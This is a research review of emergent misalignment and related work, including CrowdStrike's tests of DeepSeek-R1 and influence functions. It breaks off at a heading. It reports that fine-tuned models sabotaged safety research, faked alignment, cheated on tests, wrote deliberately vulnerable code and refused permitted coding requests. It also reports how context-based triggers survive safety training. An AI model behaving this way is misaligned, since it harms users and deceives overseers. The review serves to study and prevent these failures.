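In a series of experiments since 2025, researchers trained language models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or cheating on programming tests, and the models then misbehaved in many other ways. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want. The misbehaviour was often much more common when a prompt resembled the training data, so an ordinary feature of the prompt acted as a trigger. Nobody had planted this trigger, whereas researchers who plant one choose both the trigger and the response.

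### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples in which a user gives the assistant a Python task and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

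*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in that study at 20%. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which occurred in the training data. The rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

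The original study included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset seemed to cause broad misbehaviour. The second control is a particularly informative retraining test because only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request gives the model an explanation for the insecure code that doesn't involve bad intentions.

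The effect doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two training runs each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with insecure code in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for a consistent effect. But according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with only 32 billion weights, was one of the most affected models in the original study. The two studies used different test questions, so a strict size threshold seems unlikely but isn't ruled out.

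The rates also depend on which answers researchers count. Researchers usually leave out incoherent answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced coherence in all eight open models tested. If coherence falls a lot, the misalignment rate is calculated from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

### A deliberate trigger and an accidental one

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a deliberate trigger to the insecure-code data. They put a special marker in 6,000 requests that led to insecure code and left it out of 6,000 requests that led to secure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present and behaved well otherwise. The model probably learned to respond to the marker because it perfectly predicted insecure code in training. The training data linked the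 marker only to insecure code, but the model extended the link to misbehaviour in general.

The original dataset had no marker, yet GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when Betley and colleagues reworded the questions to evoke a coding context. Every example in the dataset contained insecure code, so code formatting could not have helped the model tell insecure examples from secure ones.

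Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss by changing the model's general tendencies or by changing how it behaves when particular features, such as a code template, are present. If every training example contains code, both changes lower the loss, and nothing limits training to one of them. A trigger can therefore form without the contrast between examples that made the planted marker so effective.

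They also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. Adding a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the request was legitimate raised the rate to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The legitimate purpose in the training data had evidently prevented the general misbehaviour, but some misbehaviour tied to context remained. In GPT-4o, the rate with the teaching prompt was only 0.3%, so the result may not extend to other models.

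### Triggers that a model infers

A trigger can also extend to subjects absent from the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of questions about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 0% for the same prompts without the fishing or maritime context. Recipes teach nothing about careers at sea, so the model must have generalised from fish to a wider subject. Its score on the TruthfulQA test of truthfulness had not fallen, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

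These rates are low and come from a few selected questions, but the effect is not unique to GPT-4o. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that after similar training, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, shows the same broad misbehaviour on prompts about the sea.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the biographical answers made up 2.9% of the data. The trained model behaved normally until a prompt asked for that format. Using the same data, Dubiński and colleagues found that the model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and that 11% of its answers to the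 general questions were misaligned. The experimenters chose the format as a trigger, but the model had to combine many individually harmless facts to infer the identity and the misbehaviour that goes with it.

A filter that examines each training example separately would probably miss data like this.

### The share of bad data

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in different proportions and trained at least three models on each mixture. They asked the eight general questions twice. The second time, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string in a template. These were the rates of misaligned answers:

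| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python template | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A GPT-4o model whose training data were 90% insecure code would therefore have passed a test without the template. With the template, even models whose data were 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave none, so the template alone did not cause them.

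For GPT-4o, the misbehaviour rate with the template hardly changed between 20% and 90% insecure code. This is probably because chat examples train the model to answer ordinary questions but rarely contain code templates, so they correct its general behaviour and leave the link with code intact. Planted triggers similarly kept working as Souly and colleagues added more ordinary data, which also contained little that contradicted the link.

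Some individual questions gave odd results that the averages don't show. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misaligned answers were sometimes less common after training on more insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues checked such results by training six models at three of the proportions, and the results did not look like noise.

### Training order, length and learning rate

The training procedure matters as well. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the models learned from insecure code first and then from up to 10,000 chat examples. With the Python template, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41% (about 10 of 2,400 answers from three training runs), compared with over 20% for the mixtures. Dubiński and colleagues rightly emphasise that some misbehaviour remained, but the later chat training had removed nearly all of it. The two experiments also used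 different amounts of chat data, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference.

To study how long to train, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open models during fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had already learned 93% of the task on average. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the extra misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill at writing insecure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

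That conclusion is too strong for misbehaviour tied to context, because their main test used plain prompts. In their follow-up with adversarial prompts, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as a model trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. In Qwen3-235B, stopping early may only have hidden the problem.

### Cheating on tests, then safety training on chat

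In reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour that the scoring rule rewards by mistake. For example, it might write a program that exits before any tests run, and the scoring software might count this as a pass. Earning a reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments that allowed such cheating, taken from the company's production training. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' goals.

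Anthropic's team then gave the models safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The prompts resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models then stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained in some agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps, for instance with software tools.

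The sequence of stages can produce this split as follows:

1. In the coding environments, training rewards cheating, and the resulting weight changes affect behaviour in both chats and agent tasks.
2. In safety training, the model answers chat prompts, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely after prompts of that kind.
3. The model produces no agent transcripts at this stage, so the training never directly penalises sabotage in them. Sabotage becomes rarer only as far as the improvement in chat carries over.
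4. Once nearly all the chat answers earn high rewards, little is left to learn from, however the model behaves as an agent.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a mechanism that would limit the carry-over. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of a good policy G and a bad policy B, where a policy is a rule for choosing outputs:

P(y | x) = w(x) · G(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) · B(y | x)

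Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and w(x) is the weight on the good policy in that context. Safety training on chat can raise w(x) to almost 1 for chat prompts without changing the bad policy, B. If w(x) stays at 0.3 for agent tasks, the model will still follow B on 70% of them. The demonstrations of this mechanism are deliberately artificial, so they show only that it is possible.

Anthropic's team found that more diverse safety training did work, according to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. This result supports this account and suggests that the split depends on which contexts the later stage covers, not just on its coming later.

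### Changing the training prompt

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad outputs in the training data but changes their prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. Prompts used after training omit this request.

Tan and colleagues first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. They then trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It still wrote insecure code without the instruction, but its broader misbehaviour nearly disappeared.

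Inoculation may work because requesting the bad output in the training prompt makes that output less surprising, so training has less to change. Similarly, a model learns little from the name `filename` if it can already predict "file" from the rest of the code. Much of what an inoculated model learns may also become tied to the request.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that requests that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful behaviour often fail to bring it out before training, possibly because the model refuses.

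*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Any fixed prompt that is present throughout training but absent from the test can tie the learned behaviour to that prompt, whatever its content. This can't be the whole explanation for insecure code, because Tan and colleagues also tried a fixed prompt that mentioned writing code but not flaws, and it did not reduce the broad misbehaviour.

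Either mechanism could turn the added request into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the Hitler data, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. They excluded one of ten models because the method had failed to suppress its persona. Most of the others rarely or never gave the name Hitler without an added instruction, but gave it almost every time with the one used in training. Some also gave it with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the name back.

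Models inoculated against misbehaviour from insecure code also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code.

Including good examples in other contexts reduces this problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six pairs of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. In each training set, 95% of the examples showed both traits and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. The team put varied, unrelated prompts on the clean examples and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. They also repeated the clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training.

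The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation. It also appeared less often than in a control that used the same examples, repeated equally often, but put the inoculation prompt on all of them. Only the prompts on the clean examples differed between these two conditions, which is good evidence that the pairing of prompts and answers affects what becomes a trigger. However, when the team simulated labelling mistakes by replacing some clean answers with ones that had the unwanted trait, the trait spread to more contexts.

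### Does inoculation work in reinforcement learning?

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using it in training its Claude models. Results were less favourable in the experiments on insecure code and the Hitler data, perhaps because those models, unlike models in reinforcement learning, had not written their own training examples.

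Dubiński and colleagues tested this difference by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with a matching inoculation prompt. With the same prompt at test time, 21.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite prompts no longer caused misbehaviour. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

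Including written reasoning in the training data also seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when it learned from another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning may work like an added explanation, since it can include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer.

Anthropic's results fit this pattern. When its team added an inoculation prompt to finished transcripts and trained on them, misbehaviour returned, especially in agent tasks. The 75 to 90% reduction was measured in tests without the inoculation prompt, so it does not show how the models behave when a user's message contains something similar. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general requests worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while training on written examples needed requests that describe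 the exact misbehaviour.

Attempts to replicate the Anthropic study have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat reliably, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs, and inoculation had no measurable benefit. The average rate of misbehaviour was highest with a prompt that asked the model to cheat. In the comments on Golechha and colleagues' post, a reader and a respondent agree that this is hard to interpret, because most rates were low and the error bars were wide.

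Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce both results in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs per condition, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting can therefore work outside Anthropic, but the replications don't show which differences in models or environments determine whether it does.

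### A bad persona, or similarity to the training data?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow training changes the model's persona, the character it adopts in its answers. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features that correspond to misaligned personas and influence emergent misalignment. A change of persona helps explain why training on insecure code can lead to something as unrelated as praise for Nazis, since a malicious character might produce both. It could also explain why Tan and colleagues saw the effect after training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

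A single persona that is always active can't explain why a Python template or a fishing trip makes so much difference. Similarity to the training data explains this better, but not why the misbehaviour is so broad once the template is present. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two ideas and propose that models learn conditional personas, which certain contexts activate. This fits the evidence best, although it partly restates that evidence and does not predict which contexts will become triggers.

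*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) takes a step towards such predictions. It reports a regular relation between how often a trained persona appears in its training subject and how often it appears in another:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_train)

Here p_train and p_new are the two rates, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A larger b means that strengthening the persona in its training subject strengthens it more in other subjects. Weight decay and low-rank fine-tuning hardly affected this relation. Restricting training to a model's early layers generally gave a larger b than restricting it to deeper ones, so the choice of weights to train can affect how far a persona spreads.

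Jose and Stastny's second experiment suggests that pre-training matters too. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then gave approving answers when asked about reward hacking, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

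Other documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. The model that learned to cheat also judged actions that way more often. Jose and Stastny infer that such documents can create a new association but not easily override one from pre-training, such as a link between cheating and being untrustworthy in general. They tested only one model, and the first set of documents had already increased one form of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. If they are right, identical fine-tuning on insecure code or test cheating could have different effects on models with different pre-training data.

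## DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words in coding prompts

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Outsiders don't know what it was trained on, whereas the researchers who studied emergent misalignment knew what they had trained their models on. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security products, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 writes insecure code more often when the prompt mentions Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike thinks this was probably unintended.

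### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike varied it by adding a phrase for the customer (such as "for an industrial control system"), a phrase for a place or group (such as "based in Tibet"), or both. This gave 121 versions, including the plain one. Each model received every task five times under each version, for a total of 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

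CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, so the filter that DeepSeek adds to its own service can't explain the results. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the service sometimes responded to sensitive topics with the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. With a prompt for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%, a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate (8.2 / 19). CrowdStrike wrote in its summary that the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rises "by up to 50%", a relative increase that is easy to misread as 50 percentage points.

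Refusal rates changed much more. R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and when it refused, the reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-sentence refusal. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes a similar mismatch between R1's reasoning and its answers to questions about Chinese history and politics.

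CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1 and two open Western models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion. It reported how often each model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase, but not how the Western models' code changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to R1.

### How firm is the rise?

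The 19% baseline comes from a prompt that mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the 8.2-point difference combines the effects of both. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research, gives a rate of 22.8% for prompts that mention industrial control systems but no place or group. If that figure comes from the same run, mentioning the control system adds 3.8 points and mentioning Tibet adds the other 4.4.

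Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, which allows a rough check against chance. The standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/250 + p₂(1 − p₂)/250)

The standard error of the difference between 19% and 27.2% is 3.8 points, so the rise is 2.2 standard errors. Between 22.8% and 27.2%, it is 3.9 points, so the rise is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. A difference of 2.2 standard errors would be fairly convincing in a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 altered prompts with the plain one, and about three or four of those would differ this much by chance. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't name the test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons.

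The experiment could still support a firmer conclusion than this single figure does. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organisations, 11 general kinds of customer and 8 places or groups. The total of 121 prompt versions fits a design that used each named organisation alone and combined each kind of customer, or none, with each place or group, or none: 13 + (11 + 1) × (8 + 1) = 121. In that case, "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 versions and 3,000 answers, which would reduce the standard error to about one point. An average rise of four points would then be hard to attribute to chance, even after correcting for testing eight phrases. CrowdStrike may have had such averages in mind when it called the effects of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significant, but it doesn't publish them.

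These calculations treat all answers as independent, but five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. A better analysis would compare the prompts task by task.

The scoring also adds doubt. A language model judge rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One person scored 85 of the answers as a check, and against those scores the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 32 answers and made about 8 mistakes. If all 8 were false alarms, the judge wrongly flagged about 15% of secure answers, and most of R1's 19% baseline could be false alarms too.

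Such errors would not by themselves create a difference between prompts, but they could if the judge reacted to the political words, which may appear in the code's comments or page titles. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed those words before scoring. Refusals also complicate the comparison for Falun Gong, because the tasks R1 agreed to do may be easier or harder than the ones it refused.

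The prompts mentioned the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the disputes in the South China Sea. The most useful missing control is a politically neutral place that seldom appears in coding requests. A prompt about a control system in Bhutan, for example, would have shown whether R1 responds to politics or to any unusual detail.

The list also included the Islamic State, and mentioning it had a large effect. Tom's Hardware gives a rate of 42.1% for control systems and says R1 refused 61% of the time. Even if refusals left only 39% of the 250 answers, the rise from 22.8% is more than three standard errors. R1 therefore seems to respond to more than Chinese political taboos.

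In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site had password storage and an administration panel but no working login check, so anyone could open the panel. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. Versions for a football fan club had milder flaws. The test illustrates the problem but measures it poorly, because CrowdStrike gives no counts for the fan club versions and the Uyghur prompt combined several triggers.

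### Later models and other testers

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the test on R1. The closest follow-up is *What's in America's Code?* by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, which tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. It used CrowdStrike's system prompt with 27 endings, including a financial institution in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organisation. It also used neutral controls, such as a local restaurant and a football club.

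That design could have answered several of the questions above, but Booz Allen reports changes in code security only for a prompt about a US federal agency. According to Fox News's summary, vulnerabilities rose by 130% in Qwen3-Coder, 20% in MiniMax M2.5 and 5% in DeepSeek V4-Pro, and hardly changed in Kimi K2.5. Claude's code became more secure. Booz Allen gives no margins of error, and it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, partly because of refusals. If those runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 endings, each combination would have about eight. With so few runs, a 5% rise doesn't show whether V4-Pro shares R1's weakness.

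Refusals persisted in V4-Pro. In one run, it reasoned that China bans Falun Gong and that it would be better to decline. According to the appendix, all the Chinese models refused every China-related version of a set of tasks for US agencies, but its chart shows average refusal rates between 8% for V4-Pro and 80% for MiniMax.

In October 2026 the Israeli company Hirundo reported a related result for Qwen3-Coder. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70% of the applications the model wrote for an American defence contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) gives this as a relative difference of 19%. The gap disappeared after Hirundo changed the model's parameters.

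If those parameters were weights, the gap depended on something in them that later changes can remove. Removing it doesn't show how it got there, just as unlearning CodeBERT's triggers didn't show where they came from. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes the company's plan to publish a "Westernized" Qwen.

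None of this replicates CrowdStrike's finding. The later tests mostly examine whether Chinese models write worse code for American institutions, but according to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. To repeat the test properly, researchers would also have to record which copy of R1 they used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed from those of other models, but answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

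### Four possible causes

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Deliberate sabotage would make this a planted backdoor, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Four unintended causes remain plausible. They predict different results for the base model (the model after pre-training only), for checkpoints saved during later training, and for topics that CrowdStrike didn't test:

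| Possible cause | Base model | Later checkpoints | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules applied in training | No effect | Effect appears when training on sensitive topics begins | Topics that the rules cover, such as Tiananmen Square |
| Emergent misalignment | No effect | Effect appears at the same stage, along with other misbehaviour | Also related topics that the rules don't mention |
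| Associations in pre-training text | Effect already present | No sudden change | Places and groups that seldom appear near good code |
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Effect probably present | Effect shrinks if training teaches the model to ignore such details | Any odd detail, including an invented place |

Chinese law requires generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had a reason to train R1 on how to handle sensitive topics. Such training is the obvious explanation for the refusals. It might also affect the code, if R1 writes shorter or more careless programs when it comes close to refusing. Phrases that cause more refusals should then also lead to more flaws in the code R1 does write. The Islamic State figures fit this prediction, but most models learn to respond cautiously to mentions of terrorist groups, whatever their country's laws.

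CrowdStrike itself suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation. Training R1 to favour the Chinese government's positions may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, so that it behaves badly when they appear. This only partly resembles the experiments on insecure code, where the models learned from examples of an assistant doing harm. R1 would have learned from refusals and official opinions, and nobody has shown that such examples make a model's code less secure. If the explanation is right, R1 should also give worse medical or financial advice to a Uyghur organisation, which is easy to test.

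The pre-training explanation does not require any political training. Tom's Hardware reports a suggestion that models see more good programming material connected with the United States than with Tibet. This might explain the results for Tibet, but it is a weaker explanation for Taiwan, which has a large technology industry. Separate rates for the two places would help test it.

The control-system figure gives some support to the distraction explanation, because a phrase with no political content seems to have raised the rate by 3.8 points, almost as much as mentioning Tibet did. But that increase is only one standard error, and writing for a control system may suggest different programming habits. Distraction also does not easily explain the Islamic State result, unless alarming details distract R1 more than dull ones.

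The smaller R1 could help show where the biases come from, but CrowdStrike doesn't pursue this. It is a 70-billion-weight Llama model that the American company Meta pre-trained and DeepSeek trained further on answers written by the full R1. CrowdStrike says that its results for the full model largely carry over and that the smaller one often shows even stronger biases. If the original Llama lacks these biases, the smaller R1 must have learned them from the full R1's answers, and DeepSeek's pre-training data can't be their direct cause in the smaller model. Comparing the smaller R1 with the original Llama would be close to a retraining test, since they share an architecture and pre-training. But CrowdStrike publishes no rates for the smaller R1 and doesn't say whether its unnamed 70-billion-weight Western model is the original Llama.

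### Why the cause remains open

Outsiders can test some of the table's predictions. DeepSeek has published the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1-Zero, which it trained from that base by reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stages that R1 went through. A base model only continues text, so a tester would have to put the phrase into something like a comment at the top of an unfinished program. If the base model already produced the flaws more often with Tibet than with Bhutan, content rules applied later could not be the whole explanation.

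Testers can also change a model's internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies features for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3, and varies their strength to see how answers to political questions change. Doing the same with CrowdStrike's coding tasks would show whether weakening the feature makes the code for prompts that mention Tibet as secure as the rest. If it did, simple distraction would be a less likely cause, but the feature could still have come from any stage of training.

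A retraining test would repeat R1's later training without the politically sensitive examples, then run the coding tasks again. Outsiders can't do this because DeepSeek has published neither those examples nor the checkpoints between R1's training stages. They could instead fine-tune one copy of another open model on invented refusals about Tibet and a second copy on equally many invented refusals about Bhutan, then compare the code each copy writes for both places. That would show whether training on refusals can make code less secure, but not whether it did so in R1.

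## Tracing a trigger to individual training examples

Outsiders can't search R1's training data for the documents that made it respond to a word such as "Tibet", but the fine-tuning data behind Chen and colleagues' triggers are public. Researchers can therefore try to find which functions in those data caused a particular wrong answer. They can use training-data attribution, which estimates how a model's output would have differed without a given training example.

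The direct way to measure one example's effect is to retrain without it and compare the results. Doing this for every example in the Python part of CodeSearchNet would take 251,820 training runs, and random variation between runs would hide most of the effects. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) tested 50 of 1,024 text sequences this way, with 50 random seeds, and needed 2,550 runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) finds that single examples have effects that show up only in averages over very many runs.

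### The influence formula

Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating the effect from the trained model. They come from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) adapted them to machine learning.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, where θ stands for the model's weights, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now count one example z slightly more, by adding ε · L(z, θ) to the average. The slope is zero at the new minimum θ_ε, so

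∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

For a small ε, the first term is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*). H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Leaving z out corresponds to ε = −1/n. The loss on a test case q then changes by

ΔL(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Reading from the right, the gradient on the training example shows how z affected the weights during training. The inverse curvature converts this effect into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the other examples strongly constrain them. The gradient on the test case converts that change into a change in the output. If L(q) is the loss for the model's wrong answer, a positive score means that leaving out z would make this answer less likely.

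### A small example

Suppose a defect detector has one adjustable weight, b. Its log-odds that a function is sound are c + b if the function contains the name `filename` and c otherwise, where c summarises the rest of the code. In the invented training data, 300 functions contain the name, 270 of them sound and 30 defective, and c is 0 for all of them. Training sets b to ln(270/30), about 2.2, so the detector gives each of these functions a 90% probability of being sound.

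A tester now takes a defective function with a c of −1, to which the detector gives a 27% probability of being sound. Renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` raises this to 77% and flips the label. To find the training functions responsible, the tester needs two quantities:

- The gradient for b is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "sound" and y is 1 for a sound function and 0 for a defective one. It is −0.1 for the 270 sound functions, 0.9 for the 30 defective ones, and 0 for every function without the name.
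- The total curvature is the sum of p(1 − p) over the 300 functions, which is 27.

Removing one of the sound functions should therefore lower b by 0.1/27, or 0.0037, and removing one of the defective functions should raise it by 0.9/27, or 0.033. The 270 sound functions rank highest, followed by all the examples without the name, and then the 30 defective functions. The estimate is accurate, since retraining without one sound function gives ln(269/30), which is 0.0037 below the original b.

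A real model has many more weights, and the test function shares many features with the training functions besides the name. The top of the ranking may then fill up with functions that merely resemble it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, deal with this by scoring each training example against two nearly identical test cases and subtracting:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

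Here I is the influence score, s⁺ is the version with the property of interest and s⁻ is the version without it. They point out that such a pair is usually unavailable in practice. But for anyone studying a trigger, the function with `path` and the same function with `filename` form such a pair.

### Making it affordable

The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers have found several ways around this:

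- K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this reduces about 350 billion entries to 1.2 million. A refinement called EK-FAC makes it possible to score models with tens of billions of weights.
- Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature altogether. It compresses the two gradients and measures how closely they point in the same direction.
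- *TRAK* (2023) also compresses the gradients, but treats the trained model as if it were linear, which makes a rough curvature correction cheap. Its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.
- *MAGIC* (2025) follows the test loss back through every update the optimiser made. This gives the exact derivative for one particular training run, but the cost makes it hard to use for many test cases.

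The formula also assumes that the weights are at a true minimum. Engineers usually stop training before that, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the curvature, but the score then estimates something else instead: how the model would respond to a change in the data while staying close to its current predictions and weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied EK-FAC to large language models, checked its estimates against this substitute target, so we can't judge from that check how well they predict the results of actual retraining.

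### How well the estimates match retraining

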